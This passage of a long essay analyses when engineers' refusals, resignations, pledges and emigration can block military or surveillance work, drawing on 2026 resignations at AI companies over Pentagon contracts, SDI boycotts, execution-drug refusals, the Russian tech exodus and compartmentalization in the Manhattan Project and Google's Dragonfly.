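Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's agreement. She objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. A Google director quit in June over the Pentagon contracts, according to *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* (Collins, 2026). Two more DeepMind researchers, Alex Turner and Andreas Kirsch, left after trying to change the company's course or losing confidence in its oversight. Turner had campaigned against the deal from inside, and Kirsch resigned in October.

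Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, first tried to persuade colleagues. When she returned from maternity leave in 2025, she asked to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel in a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. Posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Whatever its purpose, the rule made it harder for people who agreed with her to find each other.

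Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle 2026) notes that her job was to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. Her departure therefore took nobody off military work. She spoke to the press despite a contract that banned her for life from criticizing Google. In November Google told its British staff that it would not enforce that clause against former employees, which may make it easier for the next person to speak.

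Resignations spread over eight months in two companies are unlikely to set off a wave. An employee with a threshold of 3 may see one person leave in March and another in June, then forget the first by October. Each departure also removes someone who was willing to act early. If the maintainer with threshold 0 quits and colleagues see it as a personal decision, the group has lost the person most likely to start a refusal.

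### When a rival will do the work

Even a complete walkout at Google might not have kept AI out of the Pentagon's classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to provide AI for those networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google called the suppliers "a broad consortium" in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

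Suppose four companies can each supply a good enough model, and the staff of each have a 50 percent chance of making their employer refuse. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all four companies refuse is only 6 percent. Even if the staff of each company had a 90 percent chance, it would be only 66 percent.

Competition also weakens the employees' case inside each company, because executives can argue that refusing will lose the company a contract without preventing a single strike. The threshold model applies to the companies as well. Anthropic refused first, but no other major supplier was willing to be second, and the government's punishment of Anthropic gave the rest a reason to become more cautious. "We Will Not Be Divided" tried to solve this problem by getting two companies to hold out together. It left out xAI, which had already agreed to supply its models for classified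 work. A formal agreement among competitors not to sell to the government might also break antitrust law.

OpenAI's board needed its existing employees in 2023, so they did not face this problem. A rival even helped them, since Microsoft offered to hire them and did not offer the board a replacement workforce. The Maven protesters could win in 2018 because they demanded something that Google could grant on its own. Stopping the Pentagon's programme would have required Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir to refuse as well.

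The twelve maintainers are in a better position than Google's engineers if no other mechanics are available nearby. In that case, under the times assumed earlier, a joint refusal grounds the force for about three weeks, because replacements have to come from abroad. If a contractor in the next city has eight qualified mechanics ready to start on Monday, the refusal may not stop a single flight.

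## Pledges and professional codes

A maintainer who waits for a crisis to find out who else would refuse may find out too late. A pledge or professional code lets people find this out earlier, while refusing still carries little risk.

### What a promise adds

People who sign a public pledge risk their reputations if they break it, because anyone can compare their promise with their actions. The pledge also shows colleagues who agrees with them. Signers who are later ordered to do the work can point to a decision they made before the dispute began. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a guide to the ethics of signing petitions, notes that physicists could have turned down missile defence money privately. They signed a pledge mainly to tell Congress and the public where they stood.

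People who break a pledge usually risk only their reputation, but a medical board can also take away the licence a doctor needs to practise. Suppose a doctor earns $400,000 a year, and a prison offers $15,000 for help with one execution. If punishment would cost the doctor a year's income, even a 4 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $16,000, which is more than the prison's offer.

Few software engineers hold a licence that could be revoked. The council that sets American engineering licence exams dropped its software exam in 2019 because only 81 people had taken it since 2013.

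### What the codes say about harm

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, tells its members to "avoid harm". Its 2018 code defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". The code permits intentional harm if those responsible make sure it is ethically justified, so an engineer who considers a war just can work on its targeting software. Members must also report signs of danger, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

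IEEE, the largest society of electrical and electronics engineers, asks members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose dangers promptly. But a missile designer may think first of the public the missile protects. The IEEE code's clause against injuring others is narrower than the ACM's because it covers "false or malicious actions", rumours and abuse.

Neither code mentions weapons or tells members to refuse military work. Both societies can expel a member, but an expelled engineer can keep working in the same job.

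A code may still help an employee in court. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's supreme court held that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee from dismissal for refusing to violate it. But the doctor who brought the case lost, because the court saw only a difference of medical opinion between her and her employer. An engineer relying on a phrase as broad as "avoid harm" might lose for the same reason.

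### Physicists against the bomb and missile defence

In the mid-1950s the West German government wanted tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons for its new army. A group of nuclear physicists, including Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, first tried to talk the government out of the plan. On 12 April 1957, according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*, they went public with a declaration signed by eighteen scientists. The signatories wanted West Germany to give up all nuclear weapons, and said that none of them would help to make, test or use any.

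Chancellor Konrad Adenauer replied that the physicists lacked the knowledge to judge the matter, and won an absolute majority that September. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, though the warheads stayed under American control.

The government did not need the work that the eighteen refused to do, because the United States would supply the warheads and West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make its own. Their refusal would have mattered much more if a later government had wanted a German bomb, because few other people in the country could have led the work.

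In 1985, American physicists tried to boycott President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, a program meant to shoot down nuclear missiles. Its managers were recruiting university researchers, and they called the response of about 3,000 inquiries "immediate and overwhelming". Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois answered with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as reproduced by the American Physical Society.

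By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse SDI funding, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. An SDI official replied that only a small percentage of technical and engineering people had signed, and that very little of the programme was basic research. If so, universities were not a chokepoint, because the programme had the least need of the people who could most easily refuse. Companies and government laboratories did most of the work. Their staff, who had little control over where their funding came from, circulated a letter to Congress instead of a pledge. For some of them, a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign.

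The pledge also went further than many opponents of SDI wanted. In a survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 62 percent opposed deploying the system and 23 percent supported it, but 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on it.

British scientists copied the boycott. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reports that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments contacted had signed the pledge by November 1986. By then Britain had received £25.7 million in SDI contracts, and the US defence secretary assigned it another $10 million of work in December.

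SDI's budget kept growing for several years, although Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for. The government renamed the programme in 1993, after spending about $30 billion without deploying a shield. The physicists probably helped persuade Congress that the shield would not work, but there is little sign that the programme ran short of scientists.

### Promises about autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signers promised not to help develop, make, trade or use them, and not to support anyone else doing so. More than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed it. Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis both signed. Australian Defence Magazine's *Global tech leaders in pledge against autonomous weapons* also lists Jeff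 Dean, then Google's head of AI research, as a signatory.

DeepMind's founders had sought a stronger guarantee when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Hassabis, the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. But after the sale, the people with the most reason to hold Google to that term were Google employees.

In June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. Kelleher (2018) pointed out that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose". Both a relief agency and a bomber crew, for instance, could use a model that finds vehicles in satellite images.

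The principles did affect Google's business for a time, since the company cited them when it withdrew from the Pentagon's cloud competition that October. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from the principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, according to The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Human Rights Watch (2025) warned of a race to the bottom.

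In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis denied that the company's values had changed and said that a project's benefits would have to "substantially outweigh" its risks. This is a much weaker commitment, because Google's own managers weigh the benefits and risks of each contract. The employees who had pushed for the 2018 principles could not stop the company from rewriting them. The 2018 pledge was harder to remove because the signers' names were on a website Google did not control.

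### Asking the signers to keep their word

In early 2026, before resigning from DeepMind, Alex Turner tested that pledge by asking signers to oppose Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, is one participant's account of what happened. Turner warns that readers cannot verify its descriptions of people and should weigh them accordingly.

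Turner doubted that Google would care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but thought that it could not do without Dean, by then chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to act. Several senior employees also signalled that they would take a stand if he did. In Granovetter's terms, these senior employees had a threshold of 1, and the plan depended on Dean having a threshold of 0.

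Google AI scientist Jeff Dean did more than most. In February he publicly opposed autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and shared the old pledge, according to Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic*. In March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on the company.

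Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take it up. Turner then sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight rules. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, who referred Turner to their subordinates. Google signed in late April, before either senior staff member had given an assessment, and Turner left in June.

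The contract contains no binding limits, so Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. That is weak evidence, since Google might have ignored such a threat, and Turner does not disclose what Dean said at lunch. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean left in August to start a company in which Google will invest. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, but Dean said the reason was the fun and freedom of a startup. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly met with Dean and the colleagues who also left several times to try to keep them, so Turner was probably right about Dean's leverage.

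Hassabis had told staff in January, before the agreement, that he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach and considered it "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times. A signer could also argue that supplying a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting autonomous weapons. Turner replies that Google gave up its power to restrict how the Pentagon uses the model, and that not knowing about a use does not excuse it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) says that signers should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or leave.

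Turner also approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. At a Paris conference in February, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" and agreed to seek a statement from the association he leads, time permitting. The organizers promised a members' poll but never held it. The association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, gave Turner several reasons, including that Anthropic had already announced that it would not give in. Anthropic's announcement explains why the association did not rush to help the company, but not why it put no pressure on Google, which did not sign for another two months.

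### Doctors and drug makers who refuse executions

Americans have been refusing to help with executions for much longer, and some of them could lose a licence or certificate if they took part. The American Medical Association has told doctors since 1980 not to participate. Its code forbids them to choose injection sites, insert the needle or monitor the prisoner. The association cannot revoke a licence, but in 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology said it could withdraw certification from anaesthesiologists who took part. Many hospitals require that certification.

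In February 2006, two anaesthesiologists stopped the execution of Michael Morales in California. A judge had ordered the state either to have an expert make sure that Morales was unconscious or to change its drugs. The two agreed to attend but withdrew hours beforehand, when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke up. California has not executed anyone since, although lawsuits and a governor's moratorium in 2019 prolonged the delay.

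Other states found doctors willing to take part in executions or used staff with less training. Missouri relied on a surgeon who admitted in court in 2006 to being dyslexic and to giving smaller doses than the state's procedure called for. North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so, because state law required a doctor to be present.

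Drug companies caused wider delays. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it in January 2011 after Italy demanded a guarantee that none of the drug from Hospira's factory there would be used in executions. States switched to pentobarbital, but within months its Danish maker, Lundbeck, barred distributors from selling it to prisons that carried out executions. The European Union restricted exports of such drugs in December 2011. By 2016, when Pfizer tightened its controls, no approved manufacturer was openly supplying drugs for executions.

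South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, largely because it could not get lethal injection drugs. Officials said they had made more than 1,300 contacts in search of them. Suppliers refused to sell while they risked being publicly named, but in May 2023 the state passed a law to keep their names secret, and by that September it had pentobarbital.

Texas and several other states bought execution drugs from small pharmacies that mix them to order. Some states tried the sedative midazolam, and in 2014 Arizona took nearly two hours to kill Joseph Wood with a combination that included it. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina executed a prisoner by firing squad in 2025. The United States carried out 98 executions in 1999, 20 in 2016 and more than 40 in 2025. Drug shortages explain only part of the decline, because courts and juries also contributed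 to it.

These refusals lasted so long partly because drug companies earned almost nothing from executions and had much larger markets to protect. An AI company that refused the Pentagon could lose one of its biggest customers. American courts also made states justify each new drug and procedure, but a ruler who controlled the courts could have switched to a firing squad within a day.

### Should engineers overrule an elected government?

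Critics of such refusals argue that elected governments should decide defence policy. Reagan announced SDI in 1983 and won 49 states the following year. In a November 1985 poll, 58 percent of Americans thought the system could work and 27 percent did not. If the physicists had controlled something essential to the programme, a few thousand specialists could have cancelled a policy that voters had a chance to reject. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but warned against restricting research and pressuring colleagues.

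During the Pentagon dispute, Dario Amodei answered that the department may choose its contractors. The Washington Times quotes his offer to help it move smoothly to another provider. On this view, a company that declines a contract leaves the government free to carry out its policy with another supplier. That is a good answer when other suppliers exist, but a poor one at a true chokepoint, where declining the work does block the policy, so the democratic objection is strongest where refusal is most effective.

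Winning an election does not entitle a government to every citizen's labour. Many democracies with conscription exempt people who object to fighting. If a government wants software to spy on its opponents, engineers who refuse to build it may also be protecting the next election. Because they could be wrong about what the software is for, they have reason to refuse openly and explain why, so that voters and legislators can respond.

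The signers of the 2018 pledge called for laws against autonomous weapons and, since there were none, wrote that "we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard" (Fortune, 2018). Turner also concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because people with strong principles do not reliably stand firm. But a ruler who has cancelled elections can ignore or repeal such laws. The democratic case against refusing also no longer applies under such a ruler.

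## Engineers who leave the country

Engineers who do not want to work for such a ruler can leave the country. The ruler then loses their skills but also gets rid of the people most likely to object from inside. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this trade-off in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, in which "exit" means leaving and "voice" means staying and trying to change things.

Suppose a ruler's surveillance agency has 100 engineers, and 30 of them would refuse an order to track protesters. If 20 of the 30 emigrate before the order comes, only 10 of the remaining 80 would refuse, so the share of refusers falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

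Whether this helps the ruler depends on how many engineers the agency needs. If it needs 75, the original 30 dissenters could have stopped it, since that took only 26 refusals. After 20 of them leave, and until the ruler replaces them, the agency has only five people to spare, so six of the ten remaining dissenters can stop it. Once the ruler has hired 20 loyal replacements, stopping the agency takes 26 refusals again, and only ten people are willing to refuse.

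Emigration removes less dissent from a country if the engineers who leave would never have dared to refuse at home. In a harsh police state, that may be true of most of them.

East Germany provides evidence for both sides of Hirschman's trade-off. Hirschman (1993) describes how mass emigration and street protests together brought down its communist government in 1989, although until then exit and voice had mostly been alternatives. But Lueders (2021), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, found that participation in the 1989 protests was reduced by an earlier wave of emigration, which followed a reform that forced the government to issue more exit visas. Only persistent people got through the application process, so it showed the government who was likely to cause trouble. Some of these people left, and the government could repress or win over the rest. However, letting some people go also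 made more people want to leave.

### Scientists driven out of Nazi Germany

The Nazi government dismissed more than 1,000 Jewish scientists between 1933 and 1940, along with others it considered politically unreliable, according to the data company Clarivate. Many of them emigrated. Their departure shows what a state loses when its specialists leave, although these scientists had not refused to work.

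Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the dismissals to measure how much a university science department depends on its people, and Allied bombing to measure how much it depends on its buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its facilities. The dismissals continued to reduce output in the long run, after the effect of the bombing had faded.

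Losing star scientists hurt most because, as Waldinger explains, they attract other successful scientists. So a ruler who replaces a famous engineer may still struggle to recruit for years. But Waldinger cautions, in a summary published by LSE, that modern science relies much more on expensive equipment. AI does too, so a state with plenty of chips might recover from such a loss more easily than a physics department did in the 1930s.

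The countries that took in the émigrés benefited. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, compared American patents in the émigré chemists' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés drew new researchers into them. The increase lasted into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

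Neither study measured weapons work, and Germany remained good at it. During the war, German engineers built the V-2 ballistic missile and the first jet fighters to enter service. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* describes how researchers at the Kiel Institute for the World Economy gave the German army less visible help in conquering Europe.

The atomic bomb is the weapon that Germany most plausibly lost through emigration. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, worked out in 1940 that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, led the theoretical work at the American laboratory in Los Alamos. But Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading nuclear physicists. It never made the huge industrial effort that a bomb required, partly because the army doubted in 1942 that one would be ready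 in time. The exodus may have affected the war more by helping the Allies than by stopping German work.

### Russian programmers after February 2022

Many programmers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Some opposed the war, while others feared conscription or worked for companies hit by sanctions.

In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) tracked the exodus through the locations that programmers list on GitHub. Wachs identified 15,543 active developers who listed a Russian location in February 2021, and checked their profiles again in June and November 2022. By November, 11.1 percent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of developers from ten other countries in the region. Another 13.2 percent had removed or obscured their location, compared with 2.4 percent in the other countries. Some of them may have emigrated, while others may have stayed and wanted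 to hide from foreign clients that they lived in Russia.

GitHub does not verify locations, and some of the developers may have moved in the year before the invasion. The comparison with nearby countries only partly corrects for this.

The engineers who left had made an average of 418 code contributions in 2019 and 2020, compared with 301 for those who still listed a Russian location. They also had more than twice as many collaborators, so counting only the number of people who left understates Russia's loss.

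The official figure was similar to Wachs's. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, or 10 percent of the total, were abroad, according to Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022).

The number who have returned is less clear. Shadayev's ministry claimed in April 2024 that two-thirds had, according to The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024). Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *russia's IT Industry Loses Personnel and Control* (2025) reports only about 300 returns a year, but also far fewer departures, just over 20,000 in three years. The two governments are at war and have opposite reasons to exaggerate. Yet if two-thirds of 100,000 people returned, about 33,000 stayed away, so the two sides disagree less about the lasting loss than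 about how many people left and returned.

Russia also trained or hired new people. Балабанова and Лазенкова (2026) cite an April 2024 ministry statement that the number of IT specialists had grown by 13 percent. They also cite the ministry's August 2023 estimate that the industry was short of 500,000 to 700,000 people. Even if every emigrant had come home, most of that shortage would have remained.

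### Did the exodus weaken Russia's weapons or surveillance?

The clearest evidence of harm is economic. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) quotes a British intelligence assessment that Russia was almost certainly facing its worst labour shortage in decades, which would probably slow growth and might raise inflation. The assessment attributed the shortage to emigration, mobilization and an ageing population.

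Weapons production kept growing, and the reported obstacle to building more drones was getting foreign parts, not a shortage of programmers. Surveillance also continued. Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow's face-recognition cameras had helped police detain hundreds of protesters, including some they stopped on the metro after the invasion.

The people who left Russia may not have been the ones its weapons work needed. Russian law lets the state restrict foreign travel for people who know state secrets, for five years or more after they last had access. Wachs studied people who publish their code, and probably few of them designed missiles. But Russia might have built better drones if the emigrants had stayed. No study estimates how the exodus affected its weapons work.

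### Paying engineers to stay

Russia mostly tried to persuade its programmers to stay. In March 2022 it offered IT companies tax breaks and offered their employees cheap mortgages and deferral of military service. When it mobilized reservists that September, the defence ministry exempted some IT staff with relevant degrees. The government also tracked who was leaving. The digital development ministry received an analysis of the SIM cards of people who had left and come back, according to Interfax's *IT sector's backbone staff remains in Russia* (2022).

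A draft exemption that depends on a job also discourages refusal at work. A programmer who quits a surveillance company may receive a call-up notice, and a manager can threaten dissenters with the front without mentioning politics. Higher pay has a similar but weaker effect, because a well-paid engineer gives up more by refusing.

The exemption has a limit, however. It removes one reason for leaving, but does nothing for an engineer who objects to the war itself.

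### Exit bans and passports

A state can also forbid people to leave. After Russia invaded, Ukraine banned most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. In Wachs's data, 4.2 percent of Ukrainian developers had moved by November 2022, well below the Russian figure, even though Russia was bombing their cities. The ban may explain this, but Wachs notes that many developers may also have wanted to help defend the country.

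China has gone furthest in restricting travel by AI specialists. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). By May 2026 some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any foreign trip. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that officials chose whom to restrict by their importance to the country as well as by seniority or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top researchers also had to hand their passports to their employers.

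The controls reached families in September. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, relays a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. The requirement is not a blanket ban, and how many families it covers is unclear. But an engineer whose children have to stay in China has a strong reason to return from a conference.

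A new Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September lets officials ban citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The ban has no fixed time limit (Zhou, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, 2026). Officials do not have to tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security, so an engineer might learn of it only at the airport.

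China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), says officials can define security vaguely and change the definition easily.

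These controls are apparently meant to keep technology away from the United States, not to suppress objections to police work. But they would also stop an engineer who wanted to leave because of how the police used a model.

Exit bans can backfire. ThePrint suggests that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for the list. A ban also keeps dissenters in the country, so the agency with 100 engineers still has all 30 who would refuse, and they may be angrier than before. The ban does not make them do the job well unless the ruler is prepared to imprison them or force them to work.

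### Serving the state from abroad

Some emigrants keep working for the system they left. Shadayev said in December 2022 that 80 percent of the IT specialists abroad still worked for Russian companies. If so, Russian employers had lost only about 2 percent of the country's IT workforce, although 10 percent had left. WN Hub's *The Ministry of Finance of the Russian Federation believes* reports a lower estimate from the minister, that about half of those abroad still had Russian employers, which would make the loss about 5 percent.

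This is why Shadayev opposed strict limits on remote work, which he was concerned risked "pushing them to seek work in foreign companies" (The Moscow Times, 2022). A government that punished emigrants by cutting off their access would lose the work they still do for it remotely.

Remote work is less useful for the most secret tasks. A programmer in Armenia can improve commercial facial recognition software, but is unlikely to get access to a missile laboratory's isolated network. Remote work also carries a risk for the ruler, because an engineer abroad who can still change the software is beyond the reach of the ruler's police and can refuse orders with less fear than a colleague in Moscow. Relatives and property at home may reduce that freedom.

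### When leaving works

An engineer who leaves can do serious damage if their skills are rare. Replacing ordinary programmers may take weeks, but nobody could train another Hans Bethe in time for the war. The loss is even greater if others joined the team because of the person who left.

Departures also disrupt an employer more when they happen together. Suppose the surveillance agency needs 75 of its 100 engineers to keep operating and can hire three a month. If three leave each month, it can replace them indefinitely. If 30 leave in one week, it is left with 70, and hiring the five it needs takes less than two months. If each recruit also needs a year of training, the agency is short-handed for more than a year. The resignations at Google and OpenAI in 2026 came one at a time, the easiest pattern for an employer to absorb.

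Engineers who leave also need somewhere to go. Wachs found that 11.5 percent of the Russians who left moved to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with an average of 0.4 percent when the study assigned destinations at random. People without such contacts may find it harder to leave. Two years into the war, one consultancy saw a 233 percent jump in Russian tech workers' interest in European residency permits, The Moscow Times reports.

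Foreign governments can make exit more effective by admitting engineers quickly, although they have to watch for spies. The right to work locally is as important as the right to stay, because an engineer with only a residence permit may have to keep the old job and maintain the same surveillance software from abroad.

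## Secrecy, division of labour and loyalty vetting

An exit ban keeps dissenting engineers in the country and in their jobs, where they can still refuse to cooperate. A ruler who needs their skills can try to keep them ignorant of what they are building by compartmentalizing the work, so that each person knows only what their own task requires. Loyalty vetting aims to find likely dissenters before they act, and involves selecting, monitoring and removing staff according to their political reliability.

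### How dividing the work discourages refusal

Most obviously, compartmentalization hides the purpose of the work from the people doing it. Suppose one team improves a camera's performance at night, another trains a model to match faces, and a third maintains a database of names. Only the few people who connect the three systems need to know that the police will use them to find protesters, so the others see no reason to object.

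Some team members may guess the purpose of their work anyway, but they will find it hard to refuse together. Someone who has never met the other teams cannot tell how many of their members object, and asking would break the security rules. The members' willingness to refuse therefore cannot become common knowledge.

Dividing the work also spreads responsibility, because each person can regard the harm as somebody else's doing. In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants did a minor task while somebody else gave the shocks. Of 40 participants, 37 continued to the end, a much larger share than when participants gave the shocks themselves.

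### What the workers at Oak Ridge knew

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, compartmentalized the work of tens of thousands of people. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, mainly wanted to keep the bomb secret from other countries, but the same method can also keep workers from refusing to take part.

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the project's secrecy rules. People could have only the classified information they needed for their jobs. They worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers divided up factory blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one part, and bought raw materials from several suppliers to conceal what the materials were for.

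About 100,000 people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* cites a 1945 estimate in Life magazine that perhaps only a thousand people knew the work involved atoms. Bill Wilcox, a chemist there, had to call uranium by its code name, "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*. Officials gave workers at one plant a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

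Since security officers could not explain the project to workers, they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. They found no sabotage by enemy agents, but at one plant somebody drove nails through the covering of vital electric cables. The evidence pointed to disgruntled employees, which suggests that workers may sabotage a project because they resent their employer, even if they do not know what they are building.

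### Joseph Rotblat's departure

The senior scientists who designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, knew what it was for. According to the Nuclear Museum, they wore white badges that admitted them to lectures by the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only one of them who left when Germany no longer posed a nuclear threat, which suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle to refusal.

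In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that he joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944, he heard Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted the accusation, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

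He therefore appeared to his colleagues to be leaving for family reasons, so his departure could not encourage anyone with a refusal threshold of 1 to follow him. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's blog post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), wrote that Groves also tried to limit the spread of the news that Germany had no bomb, to keep the scientists working. A manager can hide a change in a project's justification even from people who know exactly what they are building.

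Rotblat may have oversimplified the story. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the head of the British team partly pushed Rotblat out to avoid a diplomatic dispute over the team's foreign members.

Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Telling engineers the purpose of a project may therefore lead few of them to refuse.

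### Google's secret search engine

Google compartmentalized Dragonfly, a project that its employees were likely to oppose. Dragonfly was a search engine for China that would block results about subjects such as human rights and link each user's searches to their phone number. Engineers began building a prototype in early 2017. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about the project. One employee said the leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations".

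Managers kept the Dragonfly teams apart and discouraged them from talking to each other, even about technical problems. They warned some employees that they could lose their jobs for discussing the project with outsiders. Executives often avoided putting anything in writing. Groves had done the same, and he called paper "a security hazard" in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project.

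Google's privacy, security and legal staff normally reviewed every new product before launch, so they were a potential chokepoint. Six to eight people worked on Dragonfly's privacy and security reviews. Yonatan Zunger, the engineer in charge of the privacy review, said that Google's head of operations in China, Scott Beaumont, wanted it to be a formality. The review warned that Google would find it difficult or impossible to resist Chinese demands for surveillance. When senior executives finally met to discuss the project in June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security team.

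The secret lasted more than 18 months, until The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018) exposed it on 1 August. A leak was likely with so many people involved. If 300 people each have a 1 percent chance of talking to a journalist, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will. With 30 people, the chance is 26 percent.

After the leak, employees soon found out more for themselves. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned over the project, wrote in The Intercept (2018) that a member of the Dragonfly team confirmed the report on an internal forum. Engineers, who could all read most of the company's source code, also searched it and found a list of forbidden search terms that included "human rights".

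The privacy team learned from the press that Dragonfly's engineers had been studying searches by people in China, collected through a website Google owned. Its members confronted the executives, and the engineers lost access to the data. According to two sources in The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), this effectively ended the project. But Google was also under pressure from other employees, human rights groups and American politicians, so the privacy team may not have stopped it alone.

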